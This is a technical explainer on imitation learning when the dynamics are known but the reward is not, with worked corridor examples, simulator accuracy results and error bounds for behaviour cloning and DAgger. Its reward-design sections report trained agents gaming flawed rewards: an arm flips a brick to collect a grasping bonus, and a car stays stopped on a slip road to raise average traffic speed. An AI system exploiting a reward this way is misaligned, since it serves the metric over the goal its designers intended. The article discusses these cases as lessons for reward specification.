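# Imitation learning with known dynamics and an unspecified reward

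## What is known and what is hidden in this problem?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act by studying recordings of an expert. In the related field of reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for what it does. The algorithm in imitation learning, usually called the learner, has to do about as well as the expert as measured by a reward that it never sees.

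In one version of the problem, the learner has the recordings and also knows, from equations or a simulator, how the world responds to each action. Only the reward is missing. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed this version in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* under the name "known-transition setting", and most of the definitions below follow theirs.

### A corridor with a wet floor

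Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor. It starts at the near end (A), steps onto a wet patch (B) and should finish at the far end (C). A drain (D) runs beside the wet patch, and a robot that slips lands in it. At every step the robot either creeps or strides. From A, both actions lead to B. On the wet patch, the robot slips one time in ten if it creeps and four times in ten if it strides. Otherwise it reaches C. From the drain, striding takes the robot to C and creeping leaves it stuck. Once the robot reaches C, it stays there. The episode lasts four steps.

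This is a small episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (here |S| = 4), a set of actions (|A| = 2), a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode (H = 4), and a distribution ρ over starting states (here always A). The transition dynamics Pₜ(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities of each next state s′ when the robot takes action a in state s at step t. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached s. Each step also has a reward rₜ(s, a) between 0 and 1.

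A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. It may vary with time, so the full policy is a list (π₁, …, π_H) with one rule per step. This is useful in the corridor, where a robot in the drain at step 3 can still reach C for the last step, but at step 4 the episode ends before climbing could increase the total reward.

The expert in this example creeps everywhere except in the drain at step 3, where it strides. A demonstration, or trajectory, records the states and actions of one episode, (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), but not the rewards. The learner receives N demonstrations, each from an independent run. In nine out of ten, the robot creeps from A to B to C, and in the rest it slips and then climbs.

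Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step the robot begins at C, and 0 otherwise. The value J(π) of a policy is its expected total reward over the episode. The expert is at C with probability 0.9 at step 3 and with certainty at step 4, so its value is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The imitation gap is the expert's value minus the learner's, J(πᴱ) − J(π). *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the term this way, and Rajaraman and colleagues call the same quantity "suboptimality". A hasty learner that strides across the wet patch and otherwise copies the expert has value 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, a gap of 0.3. A timid learner that creeps everywhere, even in the drain, has value 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, a gap of 0.1. Neither learner could calculate its own value or gap, because that requires knowing the reward.

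The definition does not require the expert to be optimal, so a learner may beat the expert, and the gap is then negative.

### Matching value without seeing the reward

The way around the missing reward is to look at where a policy goes. The occupancy measure dₜ^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step t. For the expert and the two learners it looks like this, leaving out the pairs that none of them ever reaches:

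| Step, state, action | Expert | Hasty learner | Timid learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A, creep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, B, creep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, B, stride | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, C, creep | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3, D, stride | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3, D, creep | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4, C, creep | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4, D, creep | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The expected reward at a step is the reward of each state-action pair weighted by the probability of that pair. Adding up the steps gives an identity that Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, take from Puterman's textbook on MDPs:

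J(π) = Σ dₜ^π(s, a) · rₜ(s, a), summed over all steps t, states s and actions a.

Policy and dynamics enter only through d, and the reward only through r. Subtracting one such sum from another gives the imitation gap:

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = Σ [dₜ^πᴱ(s, a) − dₜ^π(s, a)] · rₜ(s, a).

If the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures agree, every bracketed term is zero, so the gap between their values is zero for any reward. The learner can therefore match the expert's value without learning the reward.

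A learner can't be expected to match the expert exactly from a finite set of demonstrations, so the theory needs a measure of how close it comes. The usual one is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. On a finite set, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, describe it in a third way, as the largest difference in expected reward that any reward between 0 and 1 can produce. A reward of 1 on every state-action pair where the expert's probability is higher, and 0 everywhere else, produces this difference.

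The imitation gap is therefore at most the sum, over the H steps, of the total variation distances between the two occupancy measures. For the timid learner the distance is 0.1 at step 3 and 0.1 at step 4, so its gap is at most 0.2. The gap equals 0.2 if the reward function rewards striding in the drain at step 3 and being at C at step 4. For the hasty learner the sum is 1.3, of which 1 comes from step 2, where it never does what the expert does. That difference did not directly reduce its return under the reward assumed above, but the learner does not know the reward, and the expert may have crept because the reward favors quiet movement.

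Constants differ between papers because the papers assume different bounds on the reward. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), on imitation with a learned model, has a factor of 2 in the same inequality because it allows any reward function bounded in absolute value. For a reward between 0 and 1, the factor disappears because subtracting one half from the reward everywhere leaves the differences between policies unchanged and reduces the bound on its absolute value to one half.

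The identity concerns only averages. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that matching occupancy fixes the expected return but not its spread. Suppose each of two steps pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the two payments are always equal, the total is 0 or 2; if they are independent, the total is 1 half the time. Both cases have the same occupancy measure and mean return, but different risk. A small imitation gap is therefore not enough when the goal is to copy the expert's caution, as it may be in driving or finance.

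### What the learner may look at or ask

If the learner knows the dynamics, it can fill in its own columns of the table, but it can only estimate the expert's column. How much it can find out depends on its access, and Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish three settings.

In the "no-interaction" setting, the learner has only N expert trajectories. In the corridor, it sees the expert creep at A and B. With ten demonstrations, there is a 35% chance that none contains a slip, in which case the learner does not know what either action does in the drain or what the expert would do there. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions from the recorded states, belongs in this setting. Its worst-case gap can grow with the square of the horizon.

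In the known-transition setting, the learner has the same N trajectories and also knows ρ and every Pₜ exactly. Even if the robot never slips in the demonstrations, the learner knows that creeping on the wet patch lands the robot in the drain one time in ten, and that striding gets it out. The learner still does not know which action the expert would choose in the drain, and cannot infer it from the dynamics, because an expert rewarded for cleaning drains would stay there.

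In the third setting, called "active", the learner starts without a dataset. It acts in the world for N episodes and may ask for the expert's action probabilities in any state it reaches. DAgger, a well-known algorithm of this kind, alternates between running the learner's policy and asking the expert to label the states it meets. A learner in the corridor could cross the wet patch on purpose, fall into the drain, and ask for the expert's action probabilities there. It knows the slip probabilities only as far as its own falls reveal them.

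Active access therefore tells the learner about the expert, while known transitions tell it about the world, and the field's vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022), "online imitation learning" means that the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and can run policies in an environment or accurate simulator, but cannot query the expert further. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "interactive" for learners that do query the expert. It classes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, among the methods that use known dynamics or interaction with the environment without querying the expert.

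### Four strengths of "known"

"Knowing the dynamics" covers several situations of unequal strength.

The strongest form of knowledge about the dynamics is a table or formula for the transition probabilities. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, calls this a distribution model, as opposed to a sample model, which produces one outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, a distribution model lists every possible total with its probability, and a sample model rolls the dice once. With explicit probabilities, the learner can compute the occupancy measure of any policy exactly, one step at a time. The chance of being in s′ at step t + 1 is the sum, over all s and a, of dₜ^π(s, a) · Pₜ(s′ | s, a), and multiplying it by the policy's action probabilities in s′ gives the occupancy measure at step t + 1. Finding the best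 policy for a given reward is then a computational problem and no longer a statistical one, as *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. In imitation learning, the learner is then uncertain only about the expert.

The next case is a simulator that the learner can set to any state. The learner submits a state and an action and gets back one random next state. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) call this a "generative model" or "global simulator" in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, though their version also returns a reward, which is absent in imitation learning. The learner now has to estimate probabilities from repeated samples. To estimate the 10% slip rate with a standard error of one percentage point, it needs about 900 tries at creeping on the wet patch.

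Setting a simulator to an arbitrary state is hard. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, observe that for a robot arm the learner would have to know which combinations of position and velocity are physically valid. They favour "local access", a more limited form in which the simulator can return to any state it has already visited. Most simulators can do this easily by saving checkpoints.

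With a weaker simulator, the learner can only run a policy from the start, observe what happens, and restart. To study the drain it must first fall in, which takes ten episodes on average if it creeps and two and a half if it strides. This is a minor inconvenience in a four-state corridor, but in a long task, an important state may be reachable only through a sequence of moves that the learner almost never makes by chance.

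These three are ordered by strength, since explicit probabilities can imitate a resettable simulator and a resettable simulator can imitate one that only restarts. A model learned from data may be as convenient as the strongest kind, giving an answer for any state and action, but its answers can be wrong. If the robot's log holds one slip in twenty careful crossings, the estimated slip rate is 5%, half the true rate. If the robot never crept in the drain, the model's prediction for creeping there is a guess. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) notes that the errors of neural simulators (networks trained to predict what follows an action) accumulate over long predicted sequences. In *Beyond Conservatism*, the relevant error is an average over the states the policy visits, so a model can be inaccurate in places the robot never goes and still be good enough.

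Learning the model also requires interaction with the environment, so *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) counts both the N expert demonstrations and the K episodes of interaction. When the transitions are known, K is zero and the model has no error. Real simulators do have errors, and the harm these cause needs a separate analysis.

### What counts as a guarantee

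A guarantee in this field is an upper bound on the imitation gap that holds for every problem in a stated class. In the formal definition of Rajaraman and colleagues (2021), an instance consists of ρ, P, H, a reward and an expert policy. The algorithm is given ρ, P and the demonstrations, but not the reward or the expert's policy. It solves the imitation problem with error ε and confidence 1 − δ if, on every instance in the class, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most δ. Other results bound the expected gap, averaged over the expert's random demonstrations.

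The learner doesn't know the true reward, so the bound must hold for every reward in the class. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define the learner's task as choosing the policy that minimizes the largest difference in value from the expert over all rewards between 0 and 1. By the identity above, that largest difference is the sum of total variation distances.

A smaller class of possible rewards makes the task easier, but the guarantee holds only if the true reward is in that class. Suppose we know that the corridor's reward depends only on where the robot is, and not on how it moves. The hasty learner's worst possible gap then falls from 1.3 to 0.3, and the timid learner's from 0.2 to 0.1. The policies are the same as before, but the worst case is now taken over fewer rewards.

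How large a gap is also depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no gap can exceed H, so a bound above H is uninformative. A gap of 5 would be impossible in the corridor but only half a percent of the maximum in a task of 1,000 steps. Viano and colleagues avoid this dependence on H by capping the total reward of an episode at a separate constant, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues set the cap at 1. Their bounds must therefore be rescaled before they can be compared with those of Rajaraman and colleagues, which assume rewards of up to 1 per step and hold only up to constant factors.

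## Why do robots often have a good simulator but no good reward?

Rajaraman and colleagues justify the known-transition setting by pointing to robotics, where engineers may have an accurate simulator but find the expert's reward hard to summarise. One reason is that a robot arm obeys the same mechanics whether it is stacking bricks or wiping a table, so engineers can use one simulator for both tasks but need a different reward for each. Another is that engineers can correct a simulator by comparing its motions with recordings of real ones, but no sensor records how good a motion was.

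The same division appears in the software. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, comes with a physics engine, but the user defines the task, including the reward. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* explains that users can switch physics engines without changing the reward function.

### What a physics simulator computes

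MuJoCo, an engine that Google DeepMind develops, is typical of the simulators in robotics research. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its documentation on the mathematics, gives this equation of motion:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v is the list of joint velocities and v̇ is the list of joint accelerations. The matrix M describes how strongly the robot, in its current pose, resists acceleration. The term c combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, and τ is the force applied by motors, springs and dampers. Contacts and joint limits produce the force f, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. M always has an inverse, so an engine that has found f can compute the acceleration as v̇ = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c).

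The robot's action enters through τ. In MuJoCo's basic actuator model, a motor produces the force a·u + b₀ + b₁l + b₂l̇, where u is the command, l is the actuator's position and l̇ is its speed. Setting b₁ = −a and b₀ = b₂ = 0 gives the force a(u − l), which pulls the joint towards the commanded position.

The engine then advances time by a small step h. In a simple scheme, the new velocity is v + h·v̇, and the new position is the old one plus h times the new velocity. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a falling brick gains about 0.02 metres per second per step, and one second of motion takes 500 steps. Longer steps reduce computing time but eventually make the simulation unstable. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot benchmarks with steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds, where one action of the policy covers tens of steps. The dynamics P of the previous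 section are therefore a program here, not a table of probabilities. The program returns a single next state unless the user adds noise.

The hardest part is finding f. If two bodies may never overlap and push on each other only while they touch, computing the forces with friction is NP-hard, so engines approximate. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart over several steps, which leaves a convex optimisation problem that solvers handle efficiently. PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, treats contact as hard and removes an overlap within one step, up to a speed limit the user can set. MuJoCo's documentation describes both approaches as approximations to physical reality, since all real materials deform a little.

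The choice of engine also affects what a learner can do with the simulator. MuJoCo has a compact internal state that the user can read and set, so a learner can reset the simulator to a chosen state, as some theory assumes. PhysX allows this only approximately. Zhou and colleagues found that it cannot restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, and that the restored motion drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres, so they had to replay every episode from its first step.

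### How closely a simulator can fit a real arm

*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simulated robot to a real one with two seven-joint arms, using a model with 98 unknown parameters per arm. Seventy describe the mass of the links and how it is distributed, fourteen describe friction, seven the inertia of the drives, and seven a constant offset between motor current and torque. Torque measurements cannot determine all 98, because different combinations of values produce the same torques.

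The team therefore separated the unknowns as far as it could. It ran each joint forwards and backwards at constant speed and estimated friction from the difference between the two directions, since gravity roughly cancels out. It used oscillations at several frequencies to estimate the inertia of the drives. It then moved all seven joints together to refine the estimates for the links, keeping their estimated masses between 50% and 150% of the design values.

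The fitted model predicts motion well, although its parameters are not unique. In simulated replays of the left arm's test movements, the median error in joint position was 0.293°, and the largest was about 1°. In an arm one metre long, a 0.293° error at the shoulder moves the hand about 5 millimetres. On a 33-second recording not used for fitting, errors ranged from 0.35° to 2.0° across the joints of both arms.

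Objects were harder to simulate accurately. The team replayed recorded grasps with simulated copies of the objects, and even after fitting, the lid of a kettle was off by 25 millimetres in MuJoCo. When the team fitted the contact settings for a sponge in MuJoCo and then used them in PhysX, the error rose from 26 to 525 millimetres and the gripper failed to lift the sponge. New stiffness and damping values for the fingers restored the grasp. These settings evidently depend on the engine as well as the sponge, so an engineer cannot simply measure them in a laboratory. Each object appeared in only one recorded interaction, which is too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

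A simulator with these faults can still predict whether a robot will complete a task. Yang and colleagues trained policies on real data, then ran them in simulation and on real robots for 22 combinations of robot and task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed on average by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 14 combinations scored both before and after fitting, the correlation was already 0.95 before fitting. The developers were testing their own simulator on tasks they chose, but the scores agreed for rigid objects as well as for towels and clothing.

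### Where simulation is strong and where it is weak

Simulation has worked best for flight and walking. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that simulation played a key role in training drone policies that beat human champions at racing, and that four-legged robots trained in simulation walk robustly over difficult ground. Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* describes a walking policy trained in Newton, a newer open-source engine, that ran successfully on a G1 humanoid robot. Walking also involves contact, but each footfall is short and the next step can correct a small slip, which may be why approximate contact physics is often good enough.

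Handling objects requires a more accurate contact model. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that most simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies, while real links bend, joints have play and friction varies with speed. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, adds that simplified shapes and missing material properties make simulated touch unreliable. A robot also can't see every property its simulator needs. In *Physical AI* (2026), Gao, Gautam and colleagues note that a picture can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

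Soft objects are even harder to simulate, though physics engines do support them. *Isaac Lab* (2025) lists cloth, soft bodies and fluids among the things PhysX simulates. Newton has a solver for cables and cloth, but Isaac Lab's documentation describes its support for that solver as experimental, and NVIDIA counts cables among the hardest objects to simulate reliably. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that tuning a simulator's parameters often fails to match real contact, so it trains a neural network on touch data to correct the simulator's predictions.

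Some contact errors come from faulty collision detection rather than from how materials are modelled. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues examined, a policy put a can into a basket and let go. Within one physics step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark counted a failure. PhysX had calculated that the can overlapped the thin wall of the basket by about two centimetres, when the two were not touching, and had then removed the overlap in a single step. On five tasks that involve containers or bowls, 40 of the policy's 44 failures contained such an event. On the other 45 tasks in the benchmark, 12 of 146 failures did.

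The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so the fault could also reach an imitation learner through its data. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in the collision code, and with a smaller threshold the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89. People can check the dynamics against something they can observe or calculate, such as whether a can touches a wall, but they may have only their own judgement of what the robot did to check a reward against.

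### Why "drive well" is hard to write as a formula

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, maintains a reasonable speed and doesn't change lanes too often. A program can compute most of these features from the state of a simulator. To make a reward out of them, the designer must also choose weights:

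R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φ is a feature, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and each w is that feature's weight relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify the weights. They concede that the reward may be easy to name in English, since a driver perhaps maximises "personal happiness", but an algorithm needs it as a function of the state.

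Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every kilometre driven and deducts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes once every 150 kilometres then scores 50 points over that distance, and a parked car scores nothing, so the reward favours the dangerous car. If the deduction is a million, the parked car outscores every car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres. That ranking is more sensible, but a car that is still learning and crashes often may learn to stay parked. Both problems are easy to miss until someone works out which behaviour each deduction favours.

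Abbeel and Ng report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. The results can be poor even in specialists' published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one the researchers had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The review found several common design problems, though it covers only one application.

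### What happens when people write rewards

Sometimes the goal is clear, and the trouble comes from the hints designers add to help the learner reach it. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise expresses this goal, but the arm never learned the task from it because random movements almost never stack the bricks. The researchers therefore added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, along with terms that grew as the hand or the brick approached its target. With all of these terms, the arm learned to stack.

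Earlier versions of the reward failed in unexpected ways. One calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over. With another, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The researchers also succeeded without the hints by starting each training episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. From there the arm sometimes reached the goal by chance, and the simple reward was enough. Every training run succeeded within a million steps, which is less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) distinguishes exploration, the problem of experiencing a good outcome at all, from specification, the problem of knowing whether an outcome was good.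 H successive choices between left and right can lead to 2^H outcomes, so exploration may be hard even in Go, where the rules determine who won. Stacking bricks is also mainly a problem of exploration. Driving involves a specification problem, because the weights remain unknown however many outcomes the learner sees.

Designing a reward by trial and error can hide a bad specification. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards for a small grid world. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different places. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, but a learner maximises the total reward over the whole episode. A generous reward for not being thirsty can therefore make it best to stay by the water and never eat. They also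 found that designers fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using, so a reward that worked with one algorithm could fail with another.

A more capable learner may likewise expose a flaw that a weaker one did not. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in four environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that was joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small neural networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging slowed down the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never got through. More capability did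 not always do harm in these experiments, but good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that the reward is right.

### Can language models write the reward?

Language models can now write reward functions, so the obstacle is unlikely to be the code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes several reward functions, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and the model uses the results to write improved versions. These rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

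But *Eureka* also receives a measure of success for each task, which it uses to score the trained policies and choose among the rewards. For a robot hand, this may be whether the object reached its target position. Such a measure is correct but hard to learn from, and the language model is meant to turn it into a reward that guides the learner, as the hints did in the brick-stacking experiment. *Eureka* therefore addresses exploration but assumes that success has already been specified.

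When behaviour has no such measure, people have to judge it. Ma and colleagues let a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's gait, and the model revised the reward accordingly. *REvolve* (2025), by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, uses human preferences between behaviours to choose which rewards to keep after each round. Its tasks are driving, humanoid walking and hand manipulation, where good behaviour is hard to quantify.

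A language model might also predict the preferences. Its training data contain a lot about how people drive and what annoys other drivers, so its first attempt at a reward for courteous driving may well be better than an engineer's. This weakens the claim that rewards are hard to write. But where nobody can state what success is, checking the reward still requires evidence about what people want, in the form of ratings, corrections or recordings of good drivers.

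### Outcomes that a program can check

Only some robot tasks need demonstrations to define the reward. If a program can check the outcome, such as whether a brick is stacked or a part is in its slot, a reward of 1 for success is easy to write in a simulator. Demonstrations may still help the learner find the goal in these tasks.

The check is harder on a physical robot. A simulator tracks the position of every brick, while a real workshop needs cameras or other sensors to find it. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a program scored the simulated trials, but people scored the real ones and judged failures and timeouts. Even in simulation, a check on the final state can miss what happened earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that a can thrown out of the basket by the physics engine sometimes landed back in it, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

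There may be no final state to check for style, comfort or courtesy. A passenger notices hard braking, and another driver notices a car that cuts in too closely, even if both trips end at the right address without a collision. Many tasks mix the two kinds of requirement. In the corridor example, a program can easily check whether the robot has reached the far end, but not whether it should have crept there to avoid making noise. The expert's choice to creep is evidence about the need for quiet, which a reward for arriving would leave out.

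## How well can a learner do from demonstrations alone?

Behaviour cloning does not use the dynamics, so it is the baseline that a learner with a simulator has to beat. Like most supervised learning, it assumes that a model will receive the same kinds of input in use as in training. A cloned policy can break this assumption because its actions determine which states it reaches next.

### One mistake can cost the rest of the episode

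Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitation gap can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in a given state at a given step. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action, averaged over the steps and measured on the states the expert visits. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates this error rate.

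Up to its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done and has lost nothing. After that it can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps, so a first mistake at step t costs at most H − t + 1. If the error rate is ε at every step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Rajaraman and colleagues add up these costs:

gap ≤ Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

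Suppose a robot makes an error once in a thousand steps on average. It earns 1 point per step until its first error and nothing from then on. It loses an average of 4.9 points in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If each error lost it only one point, the average losses would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

The loss is even larger if the mistakes come early. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an example from the earlier paper in which the extra cost reaches nearly the full εH². The learner in this example goes wrong on the first step with probability εH and never errs anywhere else. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, it is lost from the start in one episode out of ten and loses 10 points on average, even though its error rate on the expert's states is only one in a thousand.

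### From error rates to demonstrations

This argument takes ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how small ε can get with N demonstrations when the number of states is finite and the policy can use a different rule at each step. Their cloning algorithm copies the expert's action if the demonstrations include the current state at the current step, and otherwise acts arbitrarily. If the expert is deterministic, the algorithm can err only in states that the demonstrations don't include at that step.

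Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step t with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate at that step. This bound is small for a common state, because the data almost certainly contain it, and for a very rare one, because it adds little error even if the data miss it. The bound is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is just under 0.37/N. Summing over all |S| states gives an expected error rate of at most 0.37|S|/N.

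In the corridor, the drain is the only state that ten demonstrations are likely to miss. The expert is there at step 3 with probability 0.1, and the data lack it with probability 0.35, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035.

Substituting an error rate of order |S|/N into the εH² bound gives an expected gap of order |S|H²/N for cloning. The largest possible gap is H, so keeping the gap below a fixed percentage of H requires a number of demonstrations proportional to |S|H. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed, and each demonstration is also twice as long.

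The expert may also act at random, for instance by passing an obstacle on the left half the time. The error in estimating its action probabilities, measured in total variation distance, shrinks only as √(|A|/N). Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this slow rate with a thought experiment in which the expert's random choices for every state and step are written down in advance. They compare two policies. The first always plays the first choice listed for the current state and step. The second does so only where the demonstrations reveal that choice, and picks an action at random in unseen states. On average, the first policy has the same value as the expert, and the second has the same value as a learner that copies the observed action frequencies. The two policies differ only in episodes that reach an unseen state, so the expected gap between the expert and the learner is of order |S|H² log N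 / N.

### A problem that defeats every learner

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor with the same recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues showed this by constructing a problem that is hard for every algorithm.

At each step of this problem, the agent's state is drawn at random from several ordinary states. One is common, and each of the others has probability 1/(N + 1), the value of p that maximizes p(1 − p)^N. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new draw. Any other action leads to a dead end, where the agent stays without reward until the episode ends. The expert's action is chosen at random, independently for each state and step, so knowing it for one state and step doesn't help predict it for any other.

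Consider an example with 12 states, two actions and 99 demonstrations, where ten of the states each come up one time in a hundred. The probability that the data lack a given rare state at a given step is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. When the learner reaches a state missing from the data, it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time, so its chance of a fatal mistake is about 1.8% per step. The average gap is 5.2 in an episode of 25 steps and 17.8 in one of 50. No algorithm can do better on average over the possible experts, so for every algorithm, at least one expert produces a gap this large.

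Ross and Bagnell's example is weaker in this respect. It contains a learner with error rate ε and a gap of order εH², but it gives no reason why a learner with data should have that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning has a gap of exactly zero on this example after a single demonstration. In their own problem, every learner has the same error rate because the data lack the information needed to avoid the errors.

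The problem also depends on the learner not knowing the transitions. If it knew them, it could tell which action leads to the dead end and see from the recordings that the expert never goes there. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that with known transitions and a deterministic expert, the worst-case gap is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

### What asking the expert changes

If the learner fails because it reaches states the expert never showed it, an obvious remedy is to ask the expert what to do in those states. DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues, does this in rounds. It first clones the expert from demonstrations. After each run of its current policy, it asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data, and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. It then keeps the policy that did best in validation. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super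 Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

In the worst case, however, asking the expert does not help. In the problem with the dead end, a learner that departs from the expert's action is stuck for the rest of the episode, and nothing the expert tells it there applies to any other state. The learner gets the most information by following the expert at every step, which produces N ordinary demonstrations, so the gap is still of order |S|H²/N.

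Most real mistakes are less final than this. For example, a driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back. The recoverability constant μ is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. In the corridor, μ is 1, the reward lost by creeping in the drain at step 3. In the problem with the dead end, μ is H, because a mistake on the first step loses all the reward.

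The proof by Ross and colleagues imagines a handover in the middle of an episode. The learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected reward only if the learner errs at that step, and then lowers it by at most μ. Moving it from the start of the episode to the end takes H such changes, so

gap ≤ μHε.

The ε in this bound is the learner's error rate on the states it visits. Recordings of the expert aren't enough to measure it. DAgger can measure and reduce this error rate because it collects labels in those states.

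A year after the first lower bound, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, compared the rates achievable with and without querying the expert. A learner that can query the expert during N episodes achieves a gap of order μ|S|H/N, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A learner with only N recordings still has a worst-case gap of order |S|H²/N, even when μ is only 1, because it has never seen how the expert recovers.

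*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small problems in which the expert needs one step to recover from a mistake, needs k steps, or cannot recover at all. Cloning can have a gap of order εH² in all three. DAgger's gap is of order kεH when recovery takes k steps, and εH² only when recovery is impossible. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for recoverability: the value of an action under the expert changes by at most μ per unit of change in the action. A slightly wrong steering angle then lowers the value only slightly.

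### One policy for every step

The hard problems above let the expert follow an unrelated rule at every step, but few learners in practice work this way. A typical robot controller is one neural network that uses the same weights throughout the episode, so what it learns at step 3 also applies at step 300. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth in this case without any queries to the expert.

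The learner chooses from a policy class Π, a fixed set of |Π| candidate policies. It picks the one with the smallest logarithmic loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded states and actions. This is the policy under which the demonstrations were most probable, and choosing it is already standard practice. If the class contains the expert's policy (an assumption called realizability), the expert is deterministic, and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the gap is of order H log|Π| / N.

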